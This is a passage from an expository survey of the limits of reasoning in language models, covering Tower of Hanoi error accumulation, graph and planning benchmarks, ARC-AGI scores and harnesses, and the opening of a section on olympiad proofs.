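The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size where accuracy collapsed. The chains then became shorter, although most of the token budget was unused. The shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a limit on how far these models can scale up their reasoning.

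They also report that accuracy did not improve when the prompt included an algorithm for the puzzle. For Tower of Hanoi, this was the complete recursive solution. For Checker Jumping, it was only a procedure for trying each possible move and backtracking from dead ends, which leaves all the searching to the model. The claim that models cannot follow a given procedure is therefore supported mainly by the Tower of Hanoi result. *LEAD* (2026) tests execution more fairly on the same two puzzles by putting the optimal strategy in the prompt.

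Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and went wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so Claude may have seen few of them in training. This is plausible, but they did not count examples, and River Crossing may also be harder because it offers more choices at each move.

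### Four objections

Lawsen (2025) replied within the month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. Lawsen first objected that long solutions may not fit within the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the models could not write that many for 13. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 and pointed out that the collapse comes at much smaller sizes. The full solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens.

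In the revised comment, Lawsen accepts this and argues that models choose to stop early. One model stopped partway through a solution, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early would explain unfinished lists but not wrong moves. With ten disks, models typically made their first wrong move within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves.

The objection to River Crossing was correct. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the original paper had counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable cases, but replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, so the main finding for this puzzle still holds.

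Lawsen also argued that a long list of moves is a poor test of reasoning. In Tower of Hanoi, every second move shifts the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal move of another disk. Writing out 1,023 moves therefore takes accuracy but hardly any problem-solving. Shojaee and colleagues answered that carrying out logical steps is part of reasoning, and that a model that can't do this reliably will struggle with harder work. Both points can be true, since the collapse is good evidence that these models were unreliable at long procedures but only weak evidence that they failed to understand them.

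Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to establish a reliable success rate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are standard exercises and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. That is a fair answer for Tower of Hanoi, but it matters less to a user who only wants the puzzle solved.

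### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, its chance of a perfect run of T moves is p^T. The table applies this to Tower of Hanoi.

| Accuracy per move | 7 disks (127 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 12 disks (4,095) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 88% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
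| 99.99% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

Improving a model's per-move accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% raises its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks from 36% to 90%. Someone who tested two generations only on ten disks might think the newer one had gained a new ability.

The same arithmetic makes the success rate seem to drop suddenly as the puzzle grows. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time, whatever the number of disks, has a 66% chance of solving the puzzle with 12 disks, 44% with 13, 19% with 14 and 4% with 15.

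A model that applies the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate per step will show an abrupt collapse in accuracy as puzzles get longer. This undermines a common reading of the accuracy curves. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) propose that genuine algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually with puzzle size, while an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. Yet their paper includes the formula for accumulating error. It also defines the collapse threshold as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply, and any declining curve has such a point.

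DeepSeek-R1's results fit the simple formula fairly well. It solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts, which implies an accuracy of 99.3% per move. The formula then predicts a success rate of about 3% for nine disks, and a model with that rate would fail all 25 attempts 43% of the time. R1 did collapse at nine disks, as a steady error rate would lead one to expect.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance errors by making R1 always choose its most probable next token. R1 still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This shows that random sampling is not the cause, but a model without randomness can still make mistakes that add up in the same way.

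*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers more direct support. It asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle in which the disks had random labels instead of the usual numbering by size, so that a memorized solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors. Such errors could explain the collapse without a sudden breakdown in reasoning, although the good fit does not exclude other causes.

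### Where independent errors fail as a model

Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve. If its error rate per move were constant, the length of the puzzle should not affect when it first made a mistake. It also failed on an 11-move river crossing, which shows that accuracy per move depends on the puzzle. The formula for how errors build up does not explain the error rate itself.

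In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the first models they tested got the first step right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

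Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models went wrong at turn 100. Larger models handled a long history better but were still affected by errors in it. Errors therefore made further errors more likely, contrary to the independence assumption.

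Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning models can also notice and correct a mistake, so their chance of success may be higher than p^T.

The researchers then measured how many words a model could add up in one response and be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would imply accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step, so the three models would score almost the same on a short test. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words, while R1 managed over 100. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can add numbers in separate groups, which makes the task less strictly sequential than Tower of Hanoi.

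### Solving Tower of Hanoi one move at a time

A model that writes out a whole solution has to keep track of every disk itself. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Their performance collapsed at a smaller puzzle size than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and the models often went round in loops.

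Su and colleagues suggest that models may recite memorized solutions when they write out every move at once, and that playing move by move prevents this. However, they ran each test only once, and the step-by-step runs seem to have used both models without extended reasoning. The prompt also contained all the earlier moves, so mistakes among them may have led to more, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

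*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested a stepwise approach and a dialogue between two models. A single model wrote less once it apparently predicted failure, but the pair kept working on puzzles they never solved. Longer effort alone was evidently not enough, so the shortened reasoning in the Apple study is less likely to have caused the collapse in accuracy.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the work much further and solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It gives each step to a separate model call, discards responses that show signs of trouble, and samples answers until one leads the others by a set number of votes.

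The voting has a large effect. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, all wrong answers agree. The chance that the wrong answer wins the vote is

1 / (1 + (0.99 / 0.01)^k),

or about one in a million for k = 3 and one in 100 million for k = 4. Over the whole puzzle, the chance of a perfect run is then 34% with k = 3 and 99% with k = 4. The calculation assumes that mistakes are random. If a model usually gives the same wrong answer to a particular step, as chat models did on some versions of the Alice problem, voting confirms the mistake. Someone also has to know how to divide the task into steps, which is easy for Tower of Hanoi and often the main difficulty elsewhere.

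### Graphs and proofs

The number of moves in Tower of Hanoi grows so fast that length and difficulty are hard to separate. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem that grows more slowly. The model receives a list of one-way links between numbered points and must find a path from one point to another. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of searching outwards from the start needed to identify the right first step. They also varied the number of links leaving the start.

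On an existing test of this kind, o3-mini scored 99% and R1 scored 96%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o, but the average lookahead in that test was below two. On new graphs with lookaheads of up to 800, every model's accuracy fell abruptly to almost zero. The reasoning models stayed accurate at longer lookaheads than the chat models, but generally failed at around 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more links to choose from. The full o3 model, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of paths when there were two links to choose from and none when there were more.

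The researchers checked why each response had ended and found that the reasoning models rarely reached their output limit, so the limit did not cause the failures. In 15 of 20 sampled cases where R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path, it had overlooked a link at some intermediate point. Models also failed on long chains with no branches, but they were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in the order of the path. Rameshkumar and colleagues regard this as a limit on reasoning, but it looks at least as much like difficulty finding one item in a long, disordered list hundreds of times in a row.

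They also turned the graphs into logic problems in ordinary language, with facts such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and asked only for the next step of a proof. The reasoning models' accuracy collapsed between lookaheads of about 16 and 32. When there were two possible next steps, it settled near 50%, the same as guessing.

The researchers measured how often such difficulty arises in real data. In a large graph of encyclopedia facts, and in 24 other graph collections taken together, about 99% of connections had a lookahead below 100, so most fall inside the reliable range. But in a large collection of mathematical proofs, half had more than about 16 lines and a quarter had more than about 32, which puts many of them in or beyond the range where the models failed.

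These shares are only a rough guide, because the graph figures describe pairs of points rather than questions that people ask, and one line of a proof is not equivalent to one unit of lookahead. But the models also became worse at finding a planted error in real proofs as the proofs got longer.

### Fresh problems and short searches

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) avoids two of Lawsen's objections. It generates new problems for 44 tasks, uses a solver to confirm that each has a solution, and shrinks any problem whose answer might not fit within a model's output limit. For a limit of 32,000 tokens, for example, it uses at most eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy among 101 models still fell sharply on the harder tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest group, which includes Sudoku and logic grids, and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 27%.

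The test also measured overall accuracy without tools, which fell by 16.81% for GPT-5 and by 43.95% for GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the family. Larger models apparently depend less on a program to do the work.

Models can also fail on short puzzles. In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid until they are in order, and no starting position needs more than 31 moves. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 50 random positions without tools. GPT-5 with reasoning did best, but it solved only 30% even with worked examples of a search method in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle with any prompt.

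GPT-5 could add up more than 2,000 numbers in one response, so accumulating errors over 31 moves can hardly explain this result. Unlike keeping a running total, solving the 8-puzzle requires choosing moves by searching through many possible sequences. GPT-5's score rose to 68% when it was allowed up to three more attempts from the last valid position and given an explanation of its error and the length of the shortest solution. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens.

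In a last experiment, the models chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, and none solved a single puzzle. GPT-5 returned to an earlier position every time. Each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so a model had no record of the positions it had visited or of any plan it had made. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly, but this set-up made planning unusually hard and probably accounts for part of the failure.

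### How far 2026 models have moved the failure point

Newer models can handle larger puzzles than older ones, but they still fail when the puzzles get large enough. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, among them Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high at small sizes and then fell sharply, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Newer models scored higher on the planning tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, which suggests progress, but the total scores do not show how large a problem each model could solve.

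*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with and without tools. Its task uses a hidden formula with many terms. Each term equals 1 when every input in a particular small set is 1, and a separate switch turns the term on or off. The formula gives 1 if an odd number of the active terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the first g terms and a set of new examples, and has to work out term g + 1. To do so, it calculates what the known terms contribute to each example, removes that contribution and looks for the inputs that explain what is left.

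The formulas use elementary operations but are random, so a model is extremely unlikely to have seen them in training. The depth, g, is the number of known terms. Every test starts from correct terms, so a mistake at one depth cannot carry over to the next.

| Model | Right at depth 127, without tools | Right at depth 127, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

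Smaller models collapsed at lower depths, so the failure point moves as models improve. Koplow and colleagues say tools help partly by preventing errors from accumulating, and the arithmetic supports this. At depth 127, about 64 known terms are active in each example, and one error reverses the result. With 32 examples, a model would have to evaluate about 2,000 terms. At 99.9% accuracy per term, it would get them all right only 13% of the time. A program doesn't make these errors, so a model with tools only has to write the procedure correctly once.

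Tools can also help models that learned on short problems. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to use an external memory on addition problems of up to five digits. One could then add 1,000-digit numbers, though the gains on Tower of Hanoi were smaller. In all these cases, somebody already knew a procedure that solves the problem at any length. A program helps less when the solver first has to discover the rules.

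## ARC-AGI puzzles and games from 2024 to 2026

Solving an ARC-AGI task mostly means working out its rules. The first two versions use coloured grid puzzles, and the third uses small video games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the series and tries to make each version easy for people and hard for AI.

### A different rule for every puzzle

A puzzle typically shows three pairs of grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). People see the values as colours, while language models usually receive them as numbers.

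In an easy puzzle, the first pair might have one coloured cell, a red one at the left end of row 2, and the rule turns all of row 2 red. In the second pair, a blue cell at the top of column 4 turns all of column 4 blue. In the third, a green cell at the left end of row 3 and a yellow cell at the top of column 2 produce a green row and a yellow column that cross in a green cell. The new grid has a grey cell at the left end of row 4 and an orange cell at the top of column 5. The answer is a grey row and an orange column that cross in a grey cell, because rows cover columns. The rule "green covers yellow" also fits the three examples but does not apply to grey and orange. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, so the solver has to notice what happens at the crossing.

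Chollet and colleagues argue that nobody can prepare for such puzzles by memorizing answers, because each has its own rule and very few examples. The rules use only what the researchers call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple shapes and counting, which children typically acquire before age four.

Version 2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in turn. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on the third version, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and 300 seconds for a version 2 puzzle. When version 2 launched, ARC Prize (2025) reported that each of its puzzles had been solved by at least two people.

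The foundation publishes some of the puzzles so that people and models can learn the format, and keeps the rest in two hidden sets. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which could leak because the puzzles have to pass through the developers' servers. It reserves the fully private set for its annual contest on the website Kaggle, where entries run without internet access. Commercial models' scores and the final contest scores therefore come from different puzzles.

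### From 5% to 91% on the grid puzzles

Progress on version 1 was slow at first. The winner of the 2020 contest scored 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next few years developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score had reached only about 34% by early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Among the language models themselves, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

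The foundation credits o1 and o3 with the first clear signs that a language model could adapt to an unfamiliar puzzle. In December 2024, Chollet announced that o3, then unreleased, had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set (statement reproduced in Willison 2024). With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, failing about half as many puzzles. Chollet wrote that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

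That set had 100 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), so o3 solved about 70 more than GPT-4o, a difference far too large to be due to chance. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. ARC Prize publishes them for that purpose, but o3's lead over GPT-4o may still reflect practice as well as reasoning.

Incomplete tests can also make a model look better than it is. When ARC Prize tested o4-mini at high reasoning effort, the model returned answers to only 29 of the 100 puzzles. It got 89% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against quoting that figure because the organization expected the score to fall once the model attempted harder puzzles.

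ARC Prize (2025) reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model on version 2 was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised Gemini's score to 54%, at about 38 times the cost, with a harness that made the model revise its solutions repeatedly. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and may use. By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

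The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25% on the fully private set, and that three other teams also passed 85%. These scores should be treated separately from those of general models because contest entries are purpose-built for the test, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several agents based on an open language model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder compressed the model to fit the contest's hardware and trained one version further with reinforcement learning. Frieder thinks no single component explains the score.

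Much simpler systems also do better than one might expect. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 7 million parameters that reached 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. Another, with 76,000 parameters, reached 20% on version 1 after learning only from the puzzle it was solving. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of a public set from version 2. Nobody would call these systems generally intelligent, so a score on the grid puzzles is good evidence of general ability only if nobody built or trained the system for them. It is uncertain whether commercial models meet that condition.

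### Knowing the format in advance

While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation found a sign that the model had learned the puzzles' format in training. The testers supplied the grids as numbers, and their prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which match the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

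Chollet and colleagues regard this as evidence of a new kind of overfitting, in which a model has practised on so many similar puzzles that a new one requires little adaptation. In the usual kind, a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. A developer could produce the practice puzzles by having a model invent and solve them, keeping the solutions that a program confirms, training on those and repeating the process until there were millions. Hiding the test puzzles gives little protection if they closely resemble the public ones, because the practice puzzles would cover both.

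The colour names are not enough evidence for this account. They show that the model knew the format, which it could have learned from the hundreds of public puzzles and the many online discussions of them. They do not show whether Google generated practice puzzles or how many points the knowledge added. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or measure its effect. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest, did generate large amounts of practice data, but its model with 4 billion parameters scored only 24%. Practice was evidently not enough for a high score at that size, though it might help a larger model more.

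Chollet and colleagues also argue that AI systems can reason only in fields they know well, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. That contrast is probably overstated, since strong chess players rely heavily on familiar positions.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

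The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They also checked the games against one another, and considered two too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Version 3 also addresses overfitting to the earlier versions. Version 2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas Version 3 has only 25 public games, with 55 more in the semi-private set and 55 in the fully private set. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. ARC Prize (2026) says that the hidden set makes the games impossible to memorize. As with any hidden test set, however, developers could still train models on similar games.

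The score depends on how many actions a player takes as well as on how many levels it completes. In a preview contest in 2025, both leading entries had explored as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a solution by chance, and the scoring penalizes this. Reasoning between actions doesn't count. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level l is

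S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²),

where a_l is the number of actions the model took and h_l is the human baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level the first time they played the game. An uncompleted level scores 0. The score for a game with n levels gives more weight to later levels:

game score = (1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + n·S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

A model's score on a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completes, so a model that completes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average across all games.

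Extra actions therefore lower the score sharply. If a model completes the first three levels of a five-level game but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each, each of those levels scores 0.25, and the game scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 10%. Completing all five levels at that pace would score only 25%, so a total of 10% does not mean that a model solved a tenth of the games.

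The foundation says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two people completed each one. But ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and only 145 of them (42%) completed the whole game. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did.

The table shows how general models have scored on ARC Prize's official test, which uses the semi-private games and the foundation's own harness.

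| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At launch | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% |

Faisal reports the December figures from ARC Prize's results. If every game had six levels, a model could score 0.43% by completing only the first level of five games at the human pace. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could therefore reflect a difference of only a few easy levels.

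### Three patterns in 160 replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models, mostly from the public games, to find out why they failed. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another poured or dipped the paint. It never combined these actions into a plan, and it scored 0%.

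The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout and also scored 0%. A slight visual resemblance was enough for a model to adopt a whole theory of the game and waste actions testing it. Models make a similar mistake when they answer an altered Monty Hall puzzle as if it were the original.

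In other cases a model completed a level without understanding how. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the error, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus kept to a version of its old theory and never recovered. In ar25, it discovered the second level's new mechanic at action 227 but then began to follow rules it had imagined.

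Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but did not turn them into a plan.

These examples explain particular failures well, but ARC Prize gives no counts for the three patterns. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so the researchers used a separate run that encouraged it to describe its thinking. It may have behaved differently there than in the scored run. Some of the failures may also have come from the harness, which affected what the models could remember.

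### What a model remembers between actions

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past actions and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

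OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. It did not publish a score for each setting, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The official 7.8% comes from the harder semi-private games, so it is not comparable with the 38.3%.

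The foundation kept its harness simple, giving every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the model and not the skill of the people who prepared it. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games and then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35, a game few people could finish. Neither game was among the three used to build the harnesses, so the results only partly support the foundation's conclusion that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games.

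The foundation's objection to special preparation hardly applies to OpenAI's two settings, which are not specific to ARC-AGI. People who play the games also remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down after every action. However, the official prompt told each model that its entire reply would be carried to the next turn, so Sol could have included better notes in its replies. A common harness also makes it easier to compare models from different developers.

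By September, ARC Prize was reporting scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, so the fairest comparisons are between scores in the same row of this table.

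| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Astra scored higher with more reasoning effort when it had only its own notes. When its reasoning was retained, extra effort made hardly any difference, at least partly because the scores were already close to the maximum. The Standard test cost $26,098 at the maximum effort setting, compared with $48,090 at medium, because Astra needed fewer actions to complete the games.

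The scores of other developers' models also depend on the harness. Faisal reports that with the Provider Adapter, Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%, almost twice its Standard score, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini by 20.5 points with Standard and by 2.5 with the Provider Adapter.

Groups outside the foundation have also built harnesses that score close to 100%, but only on the 25 public games. As *Schema* (2026) notes, the foundation doesn't release the hidden games for general academic use. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reached 99.95% with a harness that records the game in a log outside the model. In the research behind this design, the harness used far fewer tokens than the Schema and WorldModeler harnesses, which scored about as well.

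These results show that current models can play the public games very well when software manages their memory. They are weak evidence of how models would do on unfamiliar games, because the builders could study the public ones while they worked. To demonstrate this problem, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The main comparisons therefore measure different things:

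| Comparison | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol: 13.3% and 38.3% | Memory settings | The value of memory on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra at max effort: 62.7% and 98.6% | Memory settings | The value of memory on hidden games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% | The model | Progress when a model relies on its own notes |
| Opus 4.6 on tr87: 0% and 97.1% | A harness built for ARC-AGI-3 | The value of specialized software on one game |
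| Strands Agents: 99.95% | No matching baseline | How well a prepared system plays public games |

### Why the scores rose

The model must have improved for Astra to get its September results, although the harness also helped. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness alone, but the harness accounts only for the difference between 62.7% and 98.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's July experiment and scored only 38.3% on easier games, while Astra did far better on harder ones.

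The Standard scores support the same conclusion, rising from under 1% to 81.2% between March and December on games that stayed hidden throughout. The harness may have changed slightly during this time. OpenAI said in July that it dropped old messages, whereas ARC Prize said in September that a model's notes last throughout a game. Such a change could have helped later models, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

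The best evidence that Astra adapted better is ARC Prize's report that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A player that tried actions blindly would need many more. The figure presumably comes from runs with the Provider Adapter, since the lower Standard score would be hard to reconcile with so few actions. ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had most often failed at this step of turning separate observations into a usable theory of the game.

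Astra could have learned to do this by training on similar games. Small games are well suited to reinforcement learning because a developer can generate many of them and have a program check whether the model wins. The foundation's report on version 3 treats such training as a form of overfitting, and OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to rule it out.

The 2026 contest shows that preparing for this kind of game can be very effective. Tufa Labs won the version 3 track with 72.56%, and Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics processor. Both systems were purpose-built and played hidden games, so their scores undermine the foundation's earlier conclusion that success with specialized harnesses does not carry over to unseen games.

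Frieder's system seems to have carried over mainly a method of investigation. Its agents test their ideas about a game with short series of actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. A person playing an unfamiliar game would do well to work the same way. A general model that acquired such habits from thousands of practice games would have learned something useful, and this would count as overfitting only if the habits failed in other settings. ARC-AGI-3 cannot test whether they would, because all its games share one format and come from one studio.

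Memory explains much of why the early scores were so low, but less of the later rise. It is also hard to separate from understanding, because a model that understands a game's rules can fit them into a short note, while one that doesn't may need its whole history to make progress. This would explain why newer models do better even with the Standard harness.

The most plausible reading is that models have become much better at learning the rules of small, self-contained games, and that they need to retain their reasoning to use this ability fully. Training on similar games probably contributed, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

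The foundation is working on a fourth version, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the foundation believes that leading models can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, and it cites recent proofs in mathematics. ARC-AGI-4 is therefore meant to test what the foundation calls the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. In the first three versions, a designer had written every rule that the solver had to find.

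## New exam problems and open problems in mathematics

Testers can go further in mathematics than with ARC-AGI, where somebody knew the answer to every puzzle before a model saw it. They can use exam problems written after a model's training ended, or open problems, which nobody has solved. In either case, the model cannot have copied the solution.

A new problem isn't necessarily unfamiliar to a model. New olympiad and AIME problems resemble old ones, and a proof of an open conjecture can combine published methods. Part of the work may also be online without the tester's knowledge. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote to test models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on one of them, GPT-5.4 apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known that the preprint existed.

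### Proofs at the US olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems that require full proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the 2025 problems, starting within hours of their release. It eventually covered eleven models, each of which tried every problem four times. The four judges had competed for their countries at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of team selection. Two judges independently marked each proof out of seven, using a scheme the team had prepared from solutions on mathematics forums.

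In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test with the 2026 exam. The table shows selected scores from both years.

| Exam | Model | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3-mini | 2% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5% |
| 2025 | o3 | 22% |
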